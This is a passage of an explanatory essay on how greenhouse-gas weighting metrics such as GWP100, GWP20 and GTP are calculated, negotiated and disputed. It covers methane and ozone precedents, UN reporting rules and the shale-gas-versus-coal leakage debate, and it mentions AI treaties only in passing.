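# Disputes over greenhouse-gas weighting metrics and their lessons for weighting AI risk

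## How different greenhouse gases are put on one scale

A greenhouse gas metric converts a mass of one gas into the mass of carbon dioxide (CO2) that has the same effect on the climate, under a stated definition of "effect". A gas's weight is the number of tonnes of CO2 that one tonne of the gas counts as. Climate agreements need weights because they cover several gases: CO2 from burning fuel, methane from livestock, rice fields, landfills and gas wells, nitrous oxide from fertiliser, and a family of fluorinated gases from industry. Scientists, governments and industries have disputed methane's weight for more than thirty years because it helps determine who must cut emissions and by how much. Negotiators who wanted to limit artificial intelligence by treaty would face the same kind of problem, because they would have to add up unlike things, such as the computing power used to train a model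 and the model's resulting abilities.

Most agreements use weights to combine greenhouse gases into one total, though they could instead set a separate limit for each gas. *Metrics for methane emissions* (Moosmann and Herold, 2023), written for the Öko-Institut, a German environmental research body, explains why. A government that reports one total can set one target and show whether it is on course to meet it. It can compare a plan to seal landfills with a plan to close coal plants, and outsiders can compare its emissions with those of other governments. A company that can cut methane cheaply can also sell the saving to one that finds CO2 expensive to cut, with the weight serving as the exchange rate. At a weight of 28, capturing a tonne of methane earns the right to emit 28 tonnes of CO2, while at a weight of 80 the same capture earns the right to emit 80 tonnes.

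### Stocks and flows

Carbon dioxide has no single lifetime. Oceans and plants absorb part of any release within years, but 15 to 40 percent stays in the air for more than 1,000 years, and 10 to 25 percent for about ten thousand, according to Gillenwater and Benchimol's *Which methane GWP value do I use?* (2024). Methane disappears from the air much faster because it reacts with the hydroxyl radical, a highly reactive molecule. In its Sixth Assessment Report (AR6) of 2021, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, put methane's lifetime at 11.8 years. This is the time in which a release shrinks to about 37 percent of its original size. Roughly 18 percent is left after 20 years, 1.4 percent after 50 and almost nothing after 100.

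The difference matters most when emissions hold steady. If a new herd of cattle emits one tonne of methane every year, the amount of its methane in the air rises towards 11.8 tonnes, the level at which yearly decay equals yearly emission. It reaches about four fifths of that level in 20 years and nearly all of it in 50. After that, the herd's emissions only replace what has decayed. The CO2 from a boiler that emits one tonne a year keeps accumulating on any timescale that matters to a treaty, because much of each year's tonne stays in the air.

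Temperature follows the same pattern with a delay. According to the IPCC, the warming from a single release of CO2 stays roughly constant over time, so steady CO2 emissions add more warming every year. Steady methane emissions raise the temperature over the first few decades, after which it rises only slowly as the deep ocean continues to take up heat. Stopping that slow rise would require methane emissions to fall by around 0.3 percent a year. The herd would still keep the planet hotter than it would otherwise be for as long as it emitted methane. If the herd were removed, much of that extra warming would fade within decades, whereas the boiler's past warming would remain after it was shut down.

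So a continuing flow of methane is most naturally compared with a single release of CO2. IPCC authors Collins and Frame (2021) report in *Emission metrics in WG I Physical Science Basis* that permanently raising methane emissions by one tonne a year has about the same effect on temperature as releasing 3,000 tonnes of CO2 once. Treaties, however, add each year's methane emissions to that year's CO2 emissions, which requires a different kind of comparison.

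### The global warming potential

Radiative forcing is the change in the Earth's energy balance that a gas causes, in watts per square metre. A pulse emission is a single release, by convention one kilogram, that analysts track separately from other emissions. At the moment of release, a kilogram of methane has about 118 times the forcing of a kilogram of CO2. By the IPCC's figures, methane is about 43 times as strong per molecule, including its side effects on ozone and water vapour, and a kilogram of methane holds 2.75 times as many molecules. But the methane soon decays while much of the CO2 stays in the air, so the comparison depends on the period counted.

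The global warming potential, or GWP, adds up the forcing from each gas from the day of release to a horizon of $H$ years, and divides one sum by the other:

$$\text{GWP}_x(H)=\frac{\int_0^H RF_x(t)\,dt}{\int_0^H RF_{\text{CO}_2}(t)\,dt}$$

Here $RF_x(t)$ is the forcing that remains $t$ years after a pulse of gas $x$. CO2 has a GWP of 1 at every horizon, since the formula divides its integrated forcing by itself. Multiplying a mass of gas by its GWP gives its CO2-equivalent, the mass of CO2 that the metric treats as equal to it.

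The supplement to the IPCC's *The Earth's Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks and Climate Sensitivity* contains both sums, so anyone can redo the division. Over 100 years a kilogram of methane comes to 2.49 picowatt-years per square metre (a picowatt is a trillionth of a watt) and a kilogram of CO2 to 0.0895:

$$\text{GWP}_{100}=\frac{2.49}{0.0895}\approx 27.8$$

The IPCC gives 27.9 because it works from unrounded sums. The operator of a landfill that leaks 100 tonnes of methane therefore reports about 2,790 tonnes of CO2-equivalent. Over 20 years, the sums are 1.98 for methane and 0.0243 for CO2, and the same leak counts as about 8,120 tonnes. Over 500 years, the sums are 2.5 and 0.314, and the leak counts as 795 tonnes.

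Methane's cumulative forcing hardly grows after the first few decades. About 80 percent of its 100-year total occurs by year 20, compared with 27 percent for CO2. Between year 100 and year 500, methane's total rises from 2.49 to 2.5, while CO2's grows by a factor of 3.5. Methane's weight therefore drops from 28 to 8 almost entirely because CO2's total, the denominator, keeps growing.

Methane's 100-year weight also depends slightly on where the methane came from, though the differences are small compared with the weight's uncertainty of plus or minus 11. When methane decays, most of its carbon turns into CO2. If the methane leaked from a gas well, that CO2 is new to the air, and the IPCC includes its forcing, which raises the weight from 27.9 to 29.8. If it came from a cow, the carbon had been in the air as CO2 until grass took it up, so the IPCC adds no forcing for it. The IPCC also lowers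 the weight to 27.0 in this case, because it assumes that about a quarter of the carbon never returns to CO2 and ends up in soils and other sinks. Gillenwater and Benchimol reject this deduction for emissions accounting. They argue that much of that carbon is deposited as formaldehyde, which breaks down within days, mostly into CO2, and they would use 27.9 for methane from cows. Collins and Frame warn that anyone who has already counted the carbon as CO2 elsewhere should use the lower figure even for fossil methane, to avoid counting it twice.

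The choice of metric makes a far larger difference. The weights below come from AR6. The last two rows use the global temperature potential, or GTP, which compares the temperature change that two gases cause at a chosen later date.

| Metric | What it compares with CO2 | Fossil methane | Non-fossil methane |
|---|---|---|---|
| GWP20 | Forcing summed over 20 years | 82.5 ± 25.8 | 79.7 ± 25.8 |
| GWP100 | Forcing summed over 100 years | 29.8 ± 11 | 27.0 ± 11 |
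| GWP500 | Forcing summed over 500 years | 10.0 ± 3.8 | 7.2 ± 3.8 |
| GTP50 | Temperature change in year 50 | 13.2 ± 6.1 | 10.4 ± 6.1 |
| GTP100 | Temperature change in year 100 | 7.5 ± 2.9 | 4.7 ± 2.9 |

The highest weight for methane from cows is 17 times the lowest. Much of this spread comes from methane's short life. Nitrous oxide, which lasts 109 years, has a weight of 273 over both 20 and 100 years. Moosmann and Herold put methane at about 7 percent of Germany's greenhouse gas emissions, using an older 100-year weight of 25. With the non-fossil weights from the table and the other gases' weights unchanged, the same methane makes up about 19 percent of the total under GWP20 and a little over 1 percent under GTP100.

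A CO2-equivalent total also loses information, as any single weight must. *Overview* (Fuglestvedt, Reisinger and Korecha, 2023), a briefing for UN negotiators, quotes the IPCC's caution that gases which are equivalent on one measure need not be equivalent on another. Two emission plans with identical GWP100 totals can therefore lead to different temperatures. For plans with an even chance of keeping warming to 2°C, the IPCC estimates this ambiguity in temperature at up to 0.17°C, about a fifth of the remaining warming in those plans.

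### The ozone precedent

The form of the GWP comes from an older index, the ozone-depletion potential (ODP). The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, uses ODPs to add up the many chlorine and bromine compounds it covers. A compound's ODP is the ozone that a given mass of it destroys over its whole time in the atmosphere, divided by the ozone that the same mass of CFC-11 destroys. CFC-11, a chlorofluorocarbon that industry used in foams and refrigeration, is the reference gas, as CO2 is for the GWP. Pyle, Solomon and colleagues, in *Ozone Depletion and Chlorine Loading Potentials*, trace the idea to a 1983 proposal by Wuebbles. The IPCC has described the ODP as important in the drafting of the Protocol and its amendments.

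Calculating an ODP takes a model of the stratosphere, but Pyle and colleagues also give a simpler index that works on paper. The chlorine loading potential counts only the chlorine that a compound delivers to the stratosphere:

$$\text{CLP}_x=\frac{\tau_x}{\tau_{\text{CFC-11}}}\cdot\frac{M_{\text{CFC-11}}}{M_x}\cdot\frac{n_x}{3}$$

Here $\tau$ is the gas's lifetime, $M$ is its molecular weight and $n$ is the number of chlorine atoms per molecule, which is three for CFC-11. HCFC-22, one of the gases that industry adopted in place of CFCs, has one chlorine atom and, on their estimates, lasts 15.8 years, compared with 55 for CFC-11. Its index is therefore $(15.8/55)\times(137.4/86.5)\times(1/3)\approx 0.152$. For most gases, the index is an upper limit on the ODP.

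The formula for ozone weights has no time horizon $H$. All the compounds, including the reference gas CFC-11, eventually leave the atmosphere, so one can count the damage until it ends. CO2's summed effect is still growing after 500 years, so when CO2 is the reference, someone has to decide where to stop counting. This is probably the main reason ozone weights caused less dispute than methane's weight.

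The treaty's design probably helped too. The IPCC cites the Montreal Protocol as a precedent for sorting substances into several baskets. A weight then matters only for comparing the broadly similar compounds within a basket, and Pyle and colleagues thought that models compared similar compounds more reliably than different types. Governments also went on to phase out most of these substances, and relative weights matter less when every substance is being eliminated. Precision does not explain the lack of dispute, since Pyle and colleagues' estimates from observations put HCFC-22's ODP in the polar stratosphere some 20 to 80 percent above the range that models gave.

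Even so, the horizon problem also arose for ODPs once short-lived substitutes came into use. Assuming simple exponential decay, HCFC-22 releases about 72 percent of its chlorine within 20 years of emission, and CFC-11 about 30 percent. HCFC-22's weight relative to CFC-11 over those 20 years is therefore more than twice its long-run weight, for the same reason that methane's GWP20 exceeds its GWP100. Pyle and colleagues found that HCFCs and many halons, the bromine compounds in fire extinguishers, could have near-term effects up to two to five times as large as their long-run ODPs implied. Solomon and Albritton (1992), in *Time-dependent ozone depletion potentials for short-and long-term forecasts*, accordingly separated short-term from long-term effects and concluded that some substitutes could do significant harm in the short term.

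### The four choices inside a weight

Anyone who sets a weight has to decide which effect to count, what period to count it over, what baseline to measure it from, and who may revise the result. The IPCC glossary that Fuglestvedt and colleagues quote covers the first three of these choices but not the fourth, which is institutional.

A release of gas alters the energy balance, which alters temperature, which raises the sea and harms crops and cities. The GWP measures only the effect on the energy balance. Later effects are closer to what people care about, but each further step requires another model, which adds error. For fossil methane, the IPCC's uncertainty margin is 37 percent of the value under GWP100, compared with 39 percent under GTP100 and 46 percent under GTP50, which are both temperature metrics. Short-lived gases such as methane count for more in sea-level rise than in temperature,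 because the ocean holds heat long after the gas has gone, so methane's weight does not simply shrink with each step.

A metric requires both a time horizon and a way to weight the years within it. GWP100 weights the first hundred years equally and ignores everything later, while GTP100 counts only the hundredth year, by which time nearly all the methane has gone. Physics and chemistry do not determine the horizon. In 1990 the IPCC offered horizons of 20, 100 and 500 years as "candidates for discussion". The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, the first treaty with binding emission limits, adopted the middle one. Gillenwater and Benchimol remark that the three could as easily have been 10, 50 and 300. They regard the choice between 20 and 100 as one of policy and ethics, since it trades the interests of people now alive against those of later generations.

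The result also depends on the baseline, which is easier to overlook. A GWP compares an emission with its absence, so a country that emits a million tonnes of non-fossil methane every year counts as emitting 27 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent every year. GWP*, a newer method that mainly counts changes in the emission rate, instead compares a country's emissions with their level 20 years earlier. By Collins and Frame's arithmetic, if the country's methane emissions have been steady for more than 20 years, GWP* counts them for only about a quarter as much, or just under 7 million tonnes a year.

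The IPCC recalculates the weights in each major report but declines to recommend a metric, saying that the right one depends on the purpose. The weights change with new measurements and as the atmosphere changes, because the forcing from an extra kilogram of gas depends on how much is already there. Collins and Frame trace methane's 100-year weight from the 2013 report to the 2021 one. New forcing calculations and higher concentrations raised it from 28.5 to 35.2. Adjustments for the atmosphere's response, revised chemistry and a revised lifetime then lowered it to 26.4, and a term for how warming disturbs the carbon cycle raised it to 27.9. The net change was small, but a weight fixed halfway through these revisions would have been quite different.

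Governments choose which of these numbers to use through decisions under the UN climate convention, the UNFCCC. They do not always choose the latest or most complete one. The 2013 report gave methane a value of 28 and another of 34 that included an early estimate of the carbon-cycle term, and governments adopted 28. According to Moosmann and Herold, developing countries reported methane at 21 under a 2002 decision and developed countries at 25 under a 2013 decision, and both rules ran until 2024. For about a decade, a tonne of methane from a developed country therefore counted for 19 percent more in UN reports than a tonne from a developing one. The common value is now 28. At a workshop in June 2023, countries were still raising open questions about how to apply the metrics (UNFCCC, 2023). Moosmann and Herold expect no move to the 2021 values during the current round of pledges, which runs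 to 2030, because most countries set their targets with the 2013 figures and changing the weight partway through would make it harder to tell who had met them.

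## The case for keeping the 100-year global warming potential

The 100-year weight began as an illustration. When the IPCC introduced the global warming potential in 1990, it noted that there was no universally accepted way to combine the relevant factors into one number, and that it had chosen a simple method "to illustrate the difficulties inherent in the concept". It added that the horizons of 20, 100 and 500 years should not be considered "as having any special significance". Fuglestvedt and colleagues record that the IPCC's 1995 report gave methane a weight of 56 over 20 years, 21 over 100 years and 6.5 over 500 years.

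The history in UNFCCC's *Common metrics* dates the choice of 100 years to before the 1997 Kyoto conference, which is usually credited with it. In 1995, at the first conference under the UN climate convention, governments decided that countries converting their emissions into CO2-equivalent should use the 100-year values, though they could also use another horizon. A year later they ruled that developed countries should base any use of the metric on effects over 100 years. The Kyoto negotiators only reaffirmed this rule, but it mattered far more from then on because the Kyoto Protocol set binding limits on CO2-equivalent totals.

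Accounts differ on why governments chose a 100-year horizon. According to Moosmann and Herold, scientists in 1990 still assumed that CO2 stayed in the air for about 100 years, and the horizon later survived because a shorter one would have understated the effect of long-lived gases. *Greenhouse gas accounting metrics under the Paris Agreement*, by the climate research and policy institute Climate Analytics, instead describes the choice as a balance between short-, medium- and long-term effects. If Moosmann and Herold are right, the original reason no longer applies, and the case for the 100-year horizon depends on the reasons its defenders give today.

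### What its defenders argue

Some of those reasons concern the climate. Climate Analytics argues that a 500-year metric can lead to faster warming because it gives methane little weight, while a 20-year metric leads to higher CO2 emissions and more warming in the long run. This is a good argument against both extremes, but it would support a horizon of 70 or 150 years about as well as one of 100. Moosmann and Herold add that 100 years matches the period covered by the IPCC's scenarios, which run to 2100. The match was closer in the 1990s, because the horizon is measured from the date of each emission. For a tonne of methane released in 2030, it runs to 2130.

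The Paris Agreement of 2015 calls for a balance between emissions and removals of greenhouse gases in the second half of this century. Climate Analytics argues that this net-zero goal fits the Agreement's temperature limits if countries measure the balance with GWP100. Suppose a country has stopped emitting CO2 but still emits 100 tonnes of methane a year. At a weight of 28, it must remove 2,800 tonnes of CO2 every year to report net zero. Its steady methane emissions keep the temperature nearly level, while the removals lower it a little each year, so the country's contribution to warming shrinks. The IPCC projects the same for the world as a whole if countries cut CO2 more deeply than methane.

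Under GTP100, the metric that compares temperatures in the hundredth year, methane's weight in the IPCC's 2013 report was only 4. The same country could then report net zero after removing 400 tonnes. UNFCCC's *In-session technical workshop on findings on emission metrics* (2023) summarises a general warning IPCC authors gave at a workshop for governments that changing the metric but keeping the numerical target changes the climate outcome, perhaps unintentionally. Governments could change their targets too, but Moosmann and Herold consider that impractical because almost every country has set its pledge in GWP100 terms.

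There are also legal and commercial reasons to keep GWP100. The European Union's carbon market and several others use it, and companies have based investments on it. EU law also restricts hydrofluorocarbons, a group of refrigerant gases, largely by their CO2-equivalent. These gases would count for much less under a temperature metric, so Moosmann and Herold argue that the same policy would achieve substantially smaller reductions in CO2-equivalent terms. They also expect that if the question were reopened, lobby groups would each push for the metric that shrinks their own emissions. And they worry that climate science would lose credibility if, after 25 years of negotiations, officials began to multiply methane by 4 or 84 instead of 28. The concern about lobbying is hard to dismiss because so much money depends on the weight, but the credibility argument is weaker, since it would apply equally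 to correcting a mistake.

Moosmann and Herold also claim that GWP100 is less uncertain than its rivals, with an uncertainty margin for methane of about 40 percent, compared with 60 percent for GTP100. The IPCC's 2021 figures support this only in part. The margins are 41 and 62 percent for methane from cows and other non-fossil sources, but nearly the same for fossil methane. GWP20 has a smaller margin than both, at about 32 percent. Uncertainty is therefore a reason to prefer GWP100 to the temperature metric GTP100 for non-fossil methane, but not to GWP20.

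The claim that GWP100 values are stable has better support. Methane's 20-year weight rose by 42 percent between the 1995 report and the non-fossil values of 2021, while its 100-year weight rose by 29 percent. The 500-year weight rose by only 11 percent, though, so a government that cared only about stability would have chosen 500 years.

The IPCC's practice also supports GWP100. The IPCC's Working Group III, which assesses ways to cut emissions, used GWP100 in its 2022 report. Its representative told the workshop that most of the literature, earlier IPCC reports and the rules of the Paris Agreement used it too. There were also scientific reasons. GWP100 roughly matches the relative damage from methane at common discount rates, and in models it leads to nearly the cheapest way of limiting warming to 2°C, "even if only accidentally so".

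The case is somewhat circular, because Working Group III cites governments' decisions as a reason to use GWP100, while Moosmann and Herold cite the IPCC's use of it as a reason for governments to keep it. Widespread use of GWP100 also makes it harder to replace. Many published studies give only a GWP100 total, without the mass of each gas, so nobody can recalculate their results with another metric. The IPCC asked its authors to report each gas separately where they could.

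Moosmann and Herold go further and suggest that a new metric would call the IPCC's climate scenarios into question. This seems overstated because, as the IPCC representative explained at the workshop, the warming in a scenario depends on how much of each gas people emit. A different metric changes when or whether a scenario is counted as reaching net zero, but it doesn't change the temperature that results from given emissions.

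### The charge that 100 years is arbitrary

Some of the sharpest doubts about the GWP have come from Keith Shine, the convening lead author of the 1990 IPCC chapter that introduced it. In *The global warming potential*, a 2009 editorial comment in the journal *Climatic Change*, Shine called for an "interdisciplinary retrial" of the metric. The same year, an IPCC expert meeting in Oslo concluded that choosing any particular horizon "involves value judgments" and that the GWP was not designed with a particular policy goal in mind. The meeting did not recommend a replacement. It found the GWP still useful for policies that cover several gases, and judged that, given the state of the science, none of the alternatives under discussion could yet fully fix its shortcomings. In 2011 governments formally acknowledged that GWP100 had limitations for short-lived gases.

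Kleinberg (2020), in *The Global Warming Potential Misrepresents the Physics of Global Warming*, objects to what the GWP measures as well as to its time horizon. The GWP adds up all the energy that a gas traps, but the planet radiates extra heat back into space, which is why a large volcanic eruption changes the temperature only temporarily. The 100-year sum counts heat trapped in the first decade in full, even though much of it has left by the end of the period, so the result is not proportional to the temperature change at any date. Kleinberg finds even the debate over 20 or 100 years uninteresting, because after the first few decades only CO2's total is still changing much.

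Kleinberg proposes that policymakers compare options by their effect on temperature over time, with one curve for burning coal, for example, and another for burning gas. These curves would tell them more than a single weight does. But Kleinberg has "no ambition to displace GWP from its place in international agreements", and a curve would not work there because a government cannot add it to an inventory and a company cannot sell it. Reducing the curve to a number requires choosing a date or deciding how much each year counts, which is the kind of choice that critics found arbitrary.

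Defenders of the 100-year GWP reply that every rival metric also requires a choice. A temperature metric, such as the global temperature-change potential (GTP), needs a target date, and its values depend even more on that date than GWP values depend on the time horizon. The GTP of non-fossil methane falls by more than half when the target date moves from year 50 to year 100. GWP* needs a reference level of past emissions, and the Working Group III representative said that the choice of reference "really matters". A metric based on economic damage needs a discount rate.

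The reply is correct that governments had to choose something, but it does not show that they chose well. Most of the practical case for GWP100 would apply to any metric that had been in use for as long. If governments had settled on 20 years in 1995, countries would by now have written their pledges in GWP20, carbon markets would trade on it, and a switch to 100 years would look just as disruptive. Disruption is a fair reason not to change a metric lightly, but that reason gets stronger every year whether or not the metric is good, so it is not evidence that the metric is good.

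The reply also doesn't address a problem that appears when methane emissions fall. If a country's emissions decline steadily, the warming they cause can begin to shrink within decades. But GWP100 counts each year's methane as a positive amount of CO2, so the running total keeps growing and suggests that methane's warming is growing too. At the 2023 workshop, a participant took this to mean that GWP100 might not suit net-zero targets. The IPCC experts agreed that the running total tracks warming poorly when emissions fall, but said that GWP100 can still work reasonably well for comparing cuts in different gases. On this view, GWP100 assigns a value to one more tonne of a gas, and people go wrong when they read the sum of those values as a temperature.

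### How the official weight has changed

Keeping the 100-year horizon has not kept methane's official weight fixed, though governments have usually adopted new values years after the IPCC published them.

| IPCC report | Methane's 100-year weight | Use in UN agreements |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 21 | Kyoto's first commitment period; developing countries' reports until 2024 |
| 2007 | 25 | Kyoto's second commitment period; developed countries' reports from 2015 to 2024 |
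| 2013 | 28 | Reports under the Paris Agreement; all countries' reports since the end of 2024 |
| 2021 | 27.0 (non-fossil) and 29.8 (fossil) | Not adopted; governments are to consider an update by 2028 |

Governments never adopted the values from the 2001 report. In 2002 they decided that both developed and developing countries should keep using the 1995 values. The 2007 values took eight years to reach developed countries' annual inventories, and the 2013 values took about eleven years to become universal.

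Under the Kyoto Protocol, members had to review the weights regularly and revise them where appropriate. They did so between commitment periods, so that each country could finish a period under the weights it had started with. At a UNFCCC workshop on the Protocol's methods, most participants accepted the 2007 values as the latest science and wanted to keep the GWP itself. The Paris Agreement rulebook, which governments adopted in 2018, requires the 100-year values from the IPCC's 2013 report, or from a later one if governments agree to it. Countries may add totals under another metric, such as the GTP, as supplementary information. Under the parallel rule for the climate convention, they must then state which values they used and which IPCC report those came from.

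In 2021 governments also excluded the 2013 report's separate, higher value for fossil methane. Official totals combine all methane, although countries know which of their sources are fossil. Moosmann and Herold point out that any single value therefore misstates some emissions. The fossil value would overstate emissions from farms and landfills, and the biogenic value understates leaks from gas wells and pipelines unless the inventory counts the resulting CO2 separately.

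A participant at the 2023 workshop asked why changing the metric should be so difficult when governments had already changed the numbers several times. The IPCC experts answered that adopting a new value is different from adopting a new concept. For example, a hypothetical country might emit 80 million tonnes of CO2 and 1 million tonnes of methane in its base year, and later halve its CO2 while its methane stays the same. Raising methane's 100-year weight from 21 to 28 changes the country's total reduction from 40 percent to 37 percent. Switching to the 20-year weight of 84 would make it 24 percent, and switching to GTP100, with a weight of 4, would make it 48 percent.

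Even a small revision can cause trouble if the country has promised a fixed tonnage instead of a percentage. Raising methane's weight from 21 to 28 adds 7 million tonnes to the country's yearly total even if its emissions don't change. Revising the weights only between target periods avoids this, but it means using old science for years at a time.

### The UN talks since 2022

Governments discuss metrics in the Subsidiary Body for Scientific and Technological Advice (SBSTA), a standing committee under the climate convention that took up the subject in 2009. In 2016 it postponed its review of metrics for the Kyoto Protocol until countries considered a third commitment period. Talks continued under the convention itself, and by 2022 the main practical problem was that developed and developing countries were still reporting with different weights. The deadline for adopting a common set was still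 unsettled in a UNFCCC draft that June. In November, in Sharm el-Sheikh, governments agreed that every country would use the 2013 values by 31 December 2024. They also agreed to consider by 2028 whether the values need updating, when they review the Paris reporting rules.

The IPCC workshop of June 2023 was meant to inform the next round. One participant asked whether the UN should encourage countries to report in other metrics as well. Another wanted countries to harmonise their metrics for the global stocktake, the Paris Agreement's five-yearly review of progress. A third asked whether the goal of limiting warming to 1.5°C required a metric other than GWP100. The experts replied that cost-effectiveness alone would favour a temperature metric whose time horizon shortened by one year each year. But they said that current pledges were not consistent with 1.5°C anyway, and that science could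 not settle what to do about that.

Formal talks have been on hold since then. Metrics are not on the June 2026 agenda in UNFCCC's *Report of the Subsidiary Body for Scientific and Technological Advice* (2026) or the agenda published for November in UNFCCC's *SBSTA 65* (2026). The November conference in Antalya ended without an overall agreement after a dispute over fossil fuels, and Chatterjee and Kung's *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (2026) lists no decision on metrics among the results. SBSTA is due to return to the subject in June 2027. As of June 2026, governments had not agreed on a timetable for the IPCC's next assessment report, so the 2021 values may still be the newest available when governments decide whether to update.

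## The case for a 20-year horizon, from shale gas to New York's climate law

The simplest alternative to the 100-year weight uses the same formula with a 20-year horizon. Fossil methane then counts as 82.5 times its mass in CO2 instead of 29.8 times. Some researchers who study the gas industry prefer this weight, and New York State's climate law used a 20-year weight from 2019 until May 2026.

The argument for a 20-year horizon starts from the warming of the next few decades. In *The greenhouse gas footprint of liquefied natural gas (LNG)* (2024), Howarth, an ecologist at Cornell University, cites IPCC estimates that methane has caused about 0.5°C of warming since the late 1800s, compared with 0.75°C from CO2. Howarth argues that the speed of warming in the coming decades is critical because it could push parts of the climate system past tipping points. The Environmental Defense Fund, an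 American environmental group, adds in its questions and answers on *Greater focus needed on methane leakage from natural gas infrastructure* (2012) that faster warming leaves people and ecosystems less time to adapt.

Cutting methane slows this warming quickly, because methane decays fast and the amount in the air starts to fall soon after emissions do. A higher weight encourages such cuts, because companies that can sell their emission cuts earn more for each tonne of methane they cut.

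This is a good argument for cutting methane now, but a weaker one for a permanent 20-year weight. For a tonne of methane released in 2045, the horizon runs to 2065, and by then the decades that worry Howarth will be largely over. Howarth's objection that the 100-year horizon is arbitrary also applies equally to a 20-year one.

### The shale gas dispute

Shale gas, which companies extract by forcing water into rock at high pressure, made the choice of horizon a public controversy. Burning gas releases much less CO2 than burning coal for the same heat, and many people saw gas as a "bridge" from coal to cleaner energy. But natural gas is mostly methane, and some of it escapes unburned. Whether gas is better than coal for the climate therefore depends on how much methane leaks and how much weight it gets relative to CO2.

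Howarth, Santoro and Ingraffea (2011), in *Methane and the greenhouse-gas footprint of natural gas from shale formations*, estimated that 3.6 to 7.9 percent of a shale well's lifetime production escapes, compared with 1.7 to 6 percent for a conventional well. They attributed 1.9 percentage points to the shale well's first weeks, when the injected water flows back up carrying gas and crews drill out the plugs. Leaks and deliberate venting at the site added 0.3 to 1.9 points, and pipelines and storage added 1.4 to 3.6. The upper figure for pipelines and storage came from Texas records of gas that left the wells but had no recorded buyer.

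Howarth and colleagues gave methane weights of 105 over 20 years and 33 over 100 years, while the IPCC's values at the time were 72 and 25. Their higher values came from a 2009 study that included methane's effects on aerosols, the fine particles that influence how much sunlight reaches the ground. With these weights, shale gas had a footprint at least 20 percent larger than coal's over 20 years, and perhaps more than twice as large. Over 100 years the two fuels were comparable, and gas ranged from 18 percent below deep-mined coal to 15 percent above surface-mined coal. They concluded that shale gas might not work as a bridge fuel, but said they did not mean to justify continued use of coal or oil.

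Four critics, three of them also at Cornell, replied the same year. Their paper, *A commentary on "The greenhouse-gas footprint of natural gas in shale formations"* (Cathles, Brown and colleagues, 2011), put total leakage at 0.9 to 2.2 percent. They argued that several figures behind the 1.9 points were for gas that companies had captured and sold. For the Haynesville field in Louisiana, they said, Howarth's team had applied wells' peak production rate to the earlier period when the wells are still full of water. They said the implied loss would have been worth about a million dollars per well and created a fire hazard that no company would accept. Howarth's team had itself described the data as poorly documented, with many values taken from workshop slides.

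Cathles and colleagues also objected to comparing the fuels by the heat they release, because Americans burn coal almost entirely to make electricity. A modern gas plant turns about 60 percent of its fuel's energy into electricity, while an old coal plant turns about 30 percent. Using the 100-year weight, the team found that gas had between a third and a half of coal's footprint.

The assumed leakage rate contributed slightly more to this disagreement than the horizon did. Raising leakage from 2.2 to 7.9 percent multiplies the methane part of gas's footprint by 3.6, while switching from a 100-year to a 20-year weight multiplies it by 3.2. Comparing the fuels for electricity instead of heat also halves gas's whole footprint relative to coal's. The critics calculated that even with 7.9 percent leakage and a 20-year horizon, gas is only about as bad as coal for generating electricity.

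Later measurements fell between the two sides' leakage estimates. Howarth's 2024 study uses a leakage rate of 3.1 percent for gas burned in American power plants, based mainly on data for the Permian Basin, a large oil and gas region in Texas and New Mexico, from an aerial survey by Sherwin and colleagues. That rate is below the lowest 2011 estimate for shale gas and above the critics' highest. Leakage also varies widely by location. In the same survey, the rate was as low as 0.75 percent in part of Pennsylvania.

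In the 2012 paper *Greater focus needed on methane leakage from natural gas infrastructure*, Alvarez, Pacala and colleagues tried to avoid choosing a horizon by comparing the cumulative forcing from two technologies year by year. They called this method technology warming potentials. A GWP describes a single release, but a power plant emits for decades. Their method can account for all of those emissions and find the year, if any, in which one option becomes better than the other.

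The Environmental Defense Fund summarized the main results of the paper, which two of its scientists helped write, in *New paper quantifies what it will take to get sustained benefits* (2012). A new gas plant is better for the climate than a new coal plant from the start if less than 3.2 percent of the gas leaks. The US Environmental Protection Agency's estimate at the time was 2.4 percent, low enough for gas to have the advantage. Cars running on compressed gas would have needed leakage below 1.6 percent to benefit the climate from the start, about half the estimated rate for that use. Converting heavy diesel trucks to gas would have harmed the climate for nearly 300 years before producing any benefit.

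The 3.2 percent limit is strict because it requires gas to be better at every date. Someone willing to wait several decades for a benefit could accept more leakage. The Fund defended the strict version as a "Do No Harm" rule, under which no energy policy should increase forcing over any period. The method therefore still involves a value judgement about how long a wait is acceptable.

### Gas and coal under both horizons

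Comparing gas with coal shows when the choice of time horizon changes the result. Howarth's 2024 study gives enough data to make this comparison at any methane leakage rate, for fuels used in the country that produced them. For each megajoule of heat, burning gas emits 55 grams of CO2, and producing and transporting it emits another 12.6 grams. For coal, the figures are 99 and 3.4 grams, plus 0.21 grams of methane from the mine.

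Suppose that 4 percent of the gas leaks. It takes 20 grams of methane to produce a megajoule of heat, and the leak is

$$20 \times 0.04 \times 1.04 \approx 0.83 \text{ grams}$$

The factor of 1.04 is Howarth's allowance for the extra gas that companies must produce to replace what leaks. The IPCC's 2021 weights for fossil methane then give these totals, in grams of CO2-equivalent per megajoule of heat:

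| | Gas, 4% leakage | Coal |
|---|---|---|
| CO2 | 67.6 | 102.4 |
| Methane at a weight of 82.5 (20 years) | 68.6 | 17.3 |
| **Total over 20 years** | **136** | **120** |
| Methane at a weight of 29.8 (100 years) | 24.8 | 6.3 |
| **Total over 100 years** | **92** | **109** |

Gas is 14 percent worse than coal over 20 years and 15 percent better over 100 years, although the same physical emissions are counted in both comparisons. With the same data, the choice of horizon changes the ranking only if between about 3.1 and 6.5 percent of the gas leaks. Gas is better over both horizons at lower leakage rates and worse over both at higher rates.

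The range moves when the comparison changes. Gordon, Reuland and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating net life-cycle greenhouse gas emissions intensities from gas and coal*, compared gas with coal from mines that leak methane, which raises coal's footprint and lets gas leak more before the two are equal. The rates at which gas matches coal are as follows:

| Comparison | Over 20 years | Over 100 years |
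|---|---|---|
| Heat, Cathles and colleagues | 2% | 5.5% |
| Heat, from Howarth's 2024 data | 3.1% | 6.5% |
| Coal from leaking mines, Gordon and colleagues | 4.7% | 7.6% |
| Electricity, new gas plant and old coal plant, Cathles and colleagues | about 7.9% | 17.1 to 18.2% |

At 4 percent leakage, the ranking therefore depends on the horizon for heat, but not for a new gas plant that replaces an old coal plant. The result is closer when the coal plant is very efficient. If the gas plant converts 50 percent of its fuel's energy into electricity and the coal plant 43.3 percent, values that Cathles and colleagues also considered, the two are almost equal over 20 years and gas is about a quarter better over 100 years.

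### Exported gas

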